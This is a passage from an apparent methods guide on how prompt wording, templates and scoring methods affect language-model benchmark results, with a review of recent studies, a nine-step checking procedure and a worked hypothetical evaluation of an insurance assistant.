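A researcher who replays real conversations doesn't have to choose a wording, but few people outside the large developers have such conversations to replay. Most tests use prompts that a researcher wrote, and studies disagree about how much the results depend on the wording. Part of the disagreement is about scoring. The researcher needs to test more wordings if a new wording changes the model's answer, but she needs a better scorer if the model only phrases the same answer differently. For recent models and questions with a definite answer, it makes sense to check the scorer first, although scoring doesn't explain all the variation in results.

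### How far scores move when the wording changes

Early studies reported very large effects from changes in a prompt's wording or format. According to the literature review in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), one team found performance swings of up to 45% between prompts with the same meaning, and another found swings of up to 40% from formatting alone. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of all four models.

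Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring method affected how much results varied between prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark that differed in their instructions, option labels and way of asking for a reply. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. Their alternative let the model reply freely and had a second model judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

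With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 templates, so the true range is probably 1.7.)

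Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

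The last row shows that a judge isn't always necessary. The conventional scorer for MATH recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was as stable as the judge.

These results show that rigid scoring can create most of an apparent wording effect, but they don't rule out a real one. On GPQA Diamond, a rank correlation of 0.50 is low, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models only reduces it from 1 to 0.80. Human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The answers were always right or always wrong for only 52% of the questions. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

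*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on eight benchmarks. Besides paraphrases, it included typos, spacing errors, characters added before and after the prompt, and extra context such as a persona or an emotional phrase. A judging model checked the altered prompts, and people checked the riskiest changes. These checks found that 99.8% of the altered prompts kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

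| Model | Typos and spacing | Added characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases barely lowered the performance of these models, except for GPT-5, which agrees with Hua and colleagues. Typos lowered the performance of all of them. Romanou and colleagues warn that a model-written paraphrase may be easier to understand than ordinary human writing because it standardises the language. The paraphrase column may therefore understate the effect of people rewording a question.

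Two of their headline figures need care. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this counts any change, including a swap between two nearly equal models. They also estimate how much of the variation in correctness comes from the prompt. If pᵢ is the share of variants on which a model answers question i correctly, then:

prompt share = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ]

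This share was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each prompt ran only once, so the estimate counts random variation as sensitivity to the prompt. A model whose answers were right at random half the time would have pᵢ near 0.5 on every question and a prompt share near 100%, even though the wording had no influence. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

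The most favourable evidence comes from Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues (2026), in *CombEval*, a benchmark of counting problems. Their software writes each problem in a formal language, solves it exactly and turns it into stilted English, with phrases like "we draw 4 elements from set_0". They compared 300 of these problems with more natural rewrites that had the same formal structure. Besides the accuracy on each version, they report how often a model solved both. From these figures one can work out how often the rewrite changed whether the answer was right:

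share changed = accuracy on first version + accuracy on second version − 2 × share with both right

| Model | Original | Rewrite | Both right | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% |

Between the two versions, GPT-5.1's accuracy moved by only 2 points, but its result changed on one problem in seven. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, partly because a model that is nearly always right has little room to change. If results on the two versions were independent, they would differ on 30% of problems for GPT-5.1 and 12% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is still steadier relative to these rates.

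The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different models and measured different things. Hua and colleagues looked mainly at averages over reasonable templates, Romanou and colleagues at the worst of several changes, and Zhou and colleagues at pairs of correct answers. Reasoning may explain the remaining gap, since the models in *CombEval* could reason at length, while those in *Brittlebench* mostly had to answer with just a letter. But when Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason, the average loss from the most damaging typos and spacing errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

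Settling the matter would require testing the same current models with every kind of prompt change, scoring each reply both rigidly and by meaning, and repeating the unchanged prompt several times to measure random variation. Until then, it seems safe to say that a careful paraphrase rarely changes a strong model's average score by much on questions with definite answers. The insider-trading scenario showed that this cannot be assumed to hold for tests of behaviour.

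### When another model does the scoring

A judging model also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can matter more than the wording of the test. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models score replies from 12 datasets, using an established judging prompt and four paraphrases of it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

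When the judges repeated the same prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task, and the reported overall figure was 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. When judges scored answers for correctness from 1 to 5, kappa ranged from 0.20 for one judge to 0.85 for another, so a researcher can't assume that one judge is stable because a different judge was.

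The wording could also change how the models ranked. When a judge graded four models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between judging prompts. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. Each ranking was based on 100 examples, so some of the changes were probably between models of similar quality.

Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges, which seems to contradict this, but their judges had the much easier task of deciding whether a reply matched a known answer. The researchers also kept the judging prompt's wording fixed. A yes-or-no comparison with a reference answer is therefore the safer design when the question allows it.

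For other questions, Subasic and colleagues recommend combining several judging prompts. They tested ways of combining five prompts against human scores, and the best was to accept a score only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it. On one dataset, this gave a correlation of 0.63 with the human scores, compared with 0.54 for the plain average. The comparison favours the majority rule because that rule drops cases without a majority, and on tasks with graded scores only 59% of cases had one. The dropped cases may well be the difficult ones, and leaving them out would raise the correlation even if the accepted scores were no better.

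### What reviewers and official bodies advise

Many benchmarks skip the basic checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact matching, which gave misleading results in earlier studies of wording. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about half gave evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale like kappa).

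Several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations apply directly to prompts. Researchers should measure how much a required output format affects the score, for example by testing the format on its own and allowing retries. They should validate any software that extracts answers, and include reworded questions. They should also study the errors and change the test if those errors come from something other than the intended skill. In their GSM8K example, Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics but suggest rewording its questions and checking how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension.

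Governments have also begun to publish advice. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, was open for comment until March 2026. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice*.

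The Network's document separates how a model produces its output from how the evaluator scores it. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also divide the test items into three sets that don't overlap: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result.

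That split can leave very few questions for the final result. For GPQA Diamond, a final set of 20–30% would contain only 40 to 59 questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 6 to 7 percentage points, too large to separate most leading models. The document says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. A team that plans to try only a few wordings could reasonably reverse the proportions.

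The advice covers automated capability tests. It explicitly excludes tests of how models tend to behave and most agent-specific issues, although wording and scaffolds can have large effects in both areas.

### A checking procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first, so that a researcher finds gross errors before she pays for a full run.

1. Define the claim and the prompts it should cover. "This model can solve the task" requires only one prompt that works, but "customers will get correct answers" requires prompts like those customers write, typos included. Without this step there is no way to decide which changes in wording are relevant.

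2. Save the exact text that the model receives, after the software has applied the chat template, and read it. The prompt in the code can look right when the final text contains an inherited reply opening or an unwanted thinking section. The International Network also advises recording the model version, the provider and the settings, since a provider can serve the same model in a degraded form.

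3. Read complete outputs from every condition, including ones that the scorer marked as correct. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, a random sample of n will contain at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Fifty outputs will reveal a 5% fault 92% of the time but a 1% fault only 39% of the time. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, gives a typical example. A new prompt lowered the pass rate on a data-extraction test from 100% to 90%, because two of the 20 replies had formatting marks around the data.

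4. Run controls with parts of the prompt missing. In a no-content control, the researcher keeps the instructions and answer format but removes the question, which reveals whether the prompt pushes the model towards a particular answer. The question-only control from corruption studies works for passages and hints as well as for traces.

5. Vary the wording and the template, and repeat some prompts unchanged. The repeats show how much the results vary by chance. The researcher should combine every wording with every template, because a wording may work well in one and badly in another. As the reliability calculation for activation probes showed, more test items can't make up for having only one wording.

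6. Compare the scorer with human labels. The people who label the outputs shouldn't know which condition each came from, and the sample should include every condition. Overall agreement is not enough when one label is rare, as mentions were in Zaman and Srivastava's hint tests. Errors that fall mostly in one condition do the most damage, because they look like an effect.

7. Write down the analysis before the final run: the main measure, how to combine the wordings, which outputs to exclude and what size of effect would matter. Otherwise the researcher can choose among many reasonable analyses after seeing which one supports her claim.

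8. Do the final test on questions and wordings that played no part in the earlier steps. New questions alone are not sufficient, because a result can depend on a lucky wording just as it can on lucky questions.

9. Publish the prompts, the outputs and the result for each wording. An average of 70% could come from five wordings that all score about 70%, or from scores between 40% and 90%, and a reader who plans to use a different wording needs to know which. NIST has also published statistical models for quantifying the uncertainty in benchmark scores, with examples from 22 leading models.

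Step 5 only works if the rewordings keep the meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions when someone is in danger, shows one way to ensure this. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts under strict instructions to keep every fact, number and option. Two other models then judged each rewrite separately on four criteria, and the researchers discarded any that either judge objected to. They kept 262, read 50 of those and found no change of meaning in the ones they read. Four models behaved about the same with the rewrites as with the originals. The researchers never looked at the tested models' answers when deciding which rewrites to keep, so they could not favour ones that supported their result.

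Writing the variants by hand gives more control over what changes. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine creatures on other planets and measures how unusual the results are, compares its original prompt with five hand-written ones. These vary the verb and the words for the creature and the planet. They avoid "extraterrestrial", which might encourage strangeness, and "animal", which might limit it. The six prompts form 15 pairs, and the study reports the score differences for these pairs instead of only an overall average.

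### An invented study, from first score to decision

Suppose an insurance company has an assistant that tells customers whether their policy covers a claim. A researcher wants to know whether the assistant should reason before it answers. Reasoning would triple the cost of each reply, so she decides it must raise accuracy by at least 5 points to be worth it.

She has 400 questions, each with a passage from a policy. The correct answer is "covered" for half and "not covered" for the rest. She sets aside 300 questions for the final test. She also writes five wordings of the request and sets aside three. She has two templates, the one from the real product and a bare one with no system message, which her test software uses by default.

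Her first run uses one wording, the bare template, and the 100 remaining questions. Accuracy is 78% for direct answers and 71% with reasoning. If she stopped here, she would report that reasoning makes the assistant less accurate.

She then reads 50 outputs, 25 from each condition. She finds no problems with the direct answers. But in four of the 25 replies with reasoning, the model mentions one verdict, rejects it and ends with the correct one, and the scorer marks the reply as wrong because it takes the first verdict it finds. She changes the scorer to read the last sentence and rescores the saved outputs. Accuracy stays at 78% for direct answers but rises to 86% with reasoning, which changes the measured effect of reasoning from −7 points to +8.

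She then runs the controls. Without the policy passage, accuracy is 52% for direct answers and 54% with reasoning, so the model needs the passage. With neither passage nor question, 53 of 100 replies are "not covered", which shows no sign of a strong bias. She also tries both pilot wordings in both templates. Two colleagues label 200 of the replies without knowing which condition each came from. The repaired scorer matches their labels on 197, and its three errors are spread over both conditions.

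Before the final run, she writes down that her main result will be the average gain over the three unused wordings in the product's template. She runs all five wordings in both templates anyway, to see the spread:

| Wording | Gain from reasoning, bare template | Gain from reasoning, product template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (used in the pilot) | +9 | +3 |
| 2 (used in the pilot) | +8 | +2 |
| 3 | +7 | −1 |
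| 4 | +10 | +1 |
| 5 | +6 | 0 |

In the product's template, the gain averages 0 points across wordings 3 to 5, with a 95% interval from −3 to +3, which rules out the 5 points she needs. In the bare template, the gain averages 7.7 points across the same wordings, which would have led her to switch reasoning on.

The outputs suggest that this is because the product's system message limits replies to two sentences, so most of the "reasoning" is one short remark before the verdict. She leaves reasoning switched off, as she would have done after the faulty first run, but no longer because it seemed to harm the answers. The full study suggests that reasoning could help if the system message left room for it, so the length limit is the next thing to test.

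### What the checks cost

The number of replies needed is the number of questions multiplied by the numbers of wordings, templates and conditions. The final run above needed 300 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 6,000 replies, compared with 600 for one wording and one template. Her main result alone needed only 1,800, because it used three wordings and one template.

She could have given each question one wording at random instead of all of them, which would have estimated the average gain with only as many replies as a single wording needs. She would have learned less about each wording, but that is acceptable if she only needs to know that the average doesn't depend on one phrase.

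Combining judging prompts also costs more. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which replies need all five prompts. This cut the cost from five times that of a single judgement to about twice, and the decisions matched those of the full method in 86% of cases.

The most informative checks in the example took very little work. Reading 50 outputs took perhaps an hour and reversed the sign of the result, and rescoring the saved replies required no new ones. A team with a small budget should test fewer questions or wordings rather than skip reading the outputs.

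### Tuning a prompt until it works

A researcher who keeps adjusting a prompt until the result looks right can reach almost any conclusion without intending to mislead. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) demonstrates this with two prompts for a planning problem, one adjusted to raise the success rate on ten tasks and the other to lower it. The first asks the model to narrate a story in which the actions unfold, and it reached 80%. The second plainly asks the model to plan step by step, and it reached 30%, although most readers would probably expect it to do better.

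Publishing the final prompt doesn't reveal how many others the researcher tried. With only ten tasks, a prompt can score well by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings, each with a 50% chance of succeeding on any given task, and all results are independent. The chance that at least one wording scores 80% or more is 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰, or about 68%. In practice the chance is lower because the wordings are tested on the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent. Even so, the best score from many attempts overstates how well the prompt will do on new tasks.

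Tuning can also produce a real improvement that doesn't carry over to other kinds of task. Commey added general rules and a system message to Llama 3 8B's prompts. The pass rate rose from 53% to 67% on tests of following instructions but fell from 93% to 80% on questions that the model had to answer from supplied sources. Each change was two replies out of 15, so the results only show that such trade-offs can happen.

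Tuning is still legitimate. A prompt that confuses a model shows little about what the model can do, so a researcher who wants to measure a model's best performance has to look for a prompt that works. She needs to tune on questions separate from the test questions, report how many versions she tried, and put similar effort into each model she compares. Comparing a new method with a carefully tuned prompt to an old one with its default prompt partly measures the difference in tuning. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* also describes a simple test for published work, suggested by a colleague, in which a model paraphrases the final prompt and the researcher reports that result next to the original. If changing a few words removes the effect, the finding applies only to that prompt.

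### When one fixed prompt is right

Some systems always use the same prompt. For example, a program that sorts incoming invoices might send a model the same instructions every time, with a different invoice attached. The relevant score is then the one for those instructions, not an average that includes wordings the program never uses. The researcher should keep the instructions and template fixed and test them on a range of invoices, including badly scanned and unusual ones.

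The insurance company's assistant has a fixed system message, so the researcher was right to base her decision on the product's template. But its customers phrase their questions in many ways, and a single tidy version of each question would not represent that variety.

A fixed prompt is also useful for tracking changes in a system over time, because a team that changes the wording and the model at once can't tell which of them altered the score. But the old prompt may not suit the model after it changes, and a lower score may only mean that the replies have a new format. A team with a fixed prompt doesn't need to average over wordings, but it still has to read outputs and validate the scorer, and it has to repeat those checks whenever it changes the instructions or the provider updates the model.
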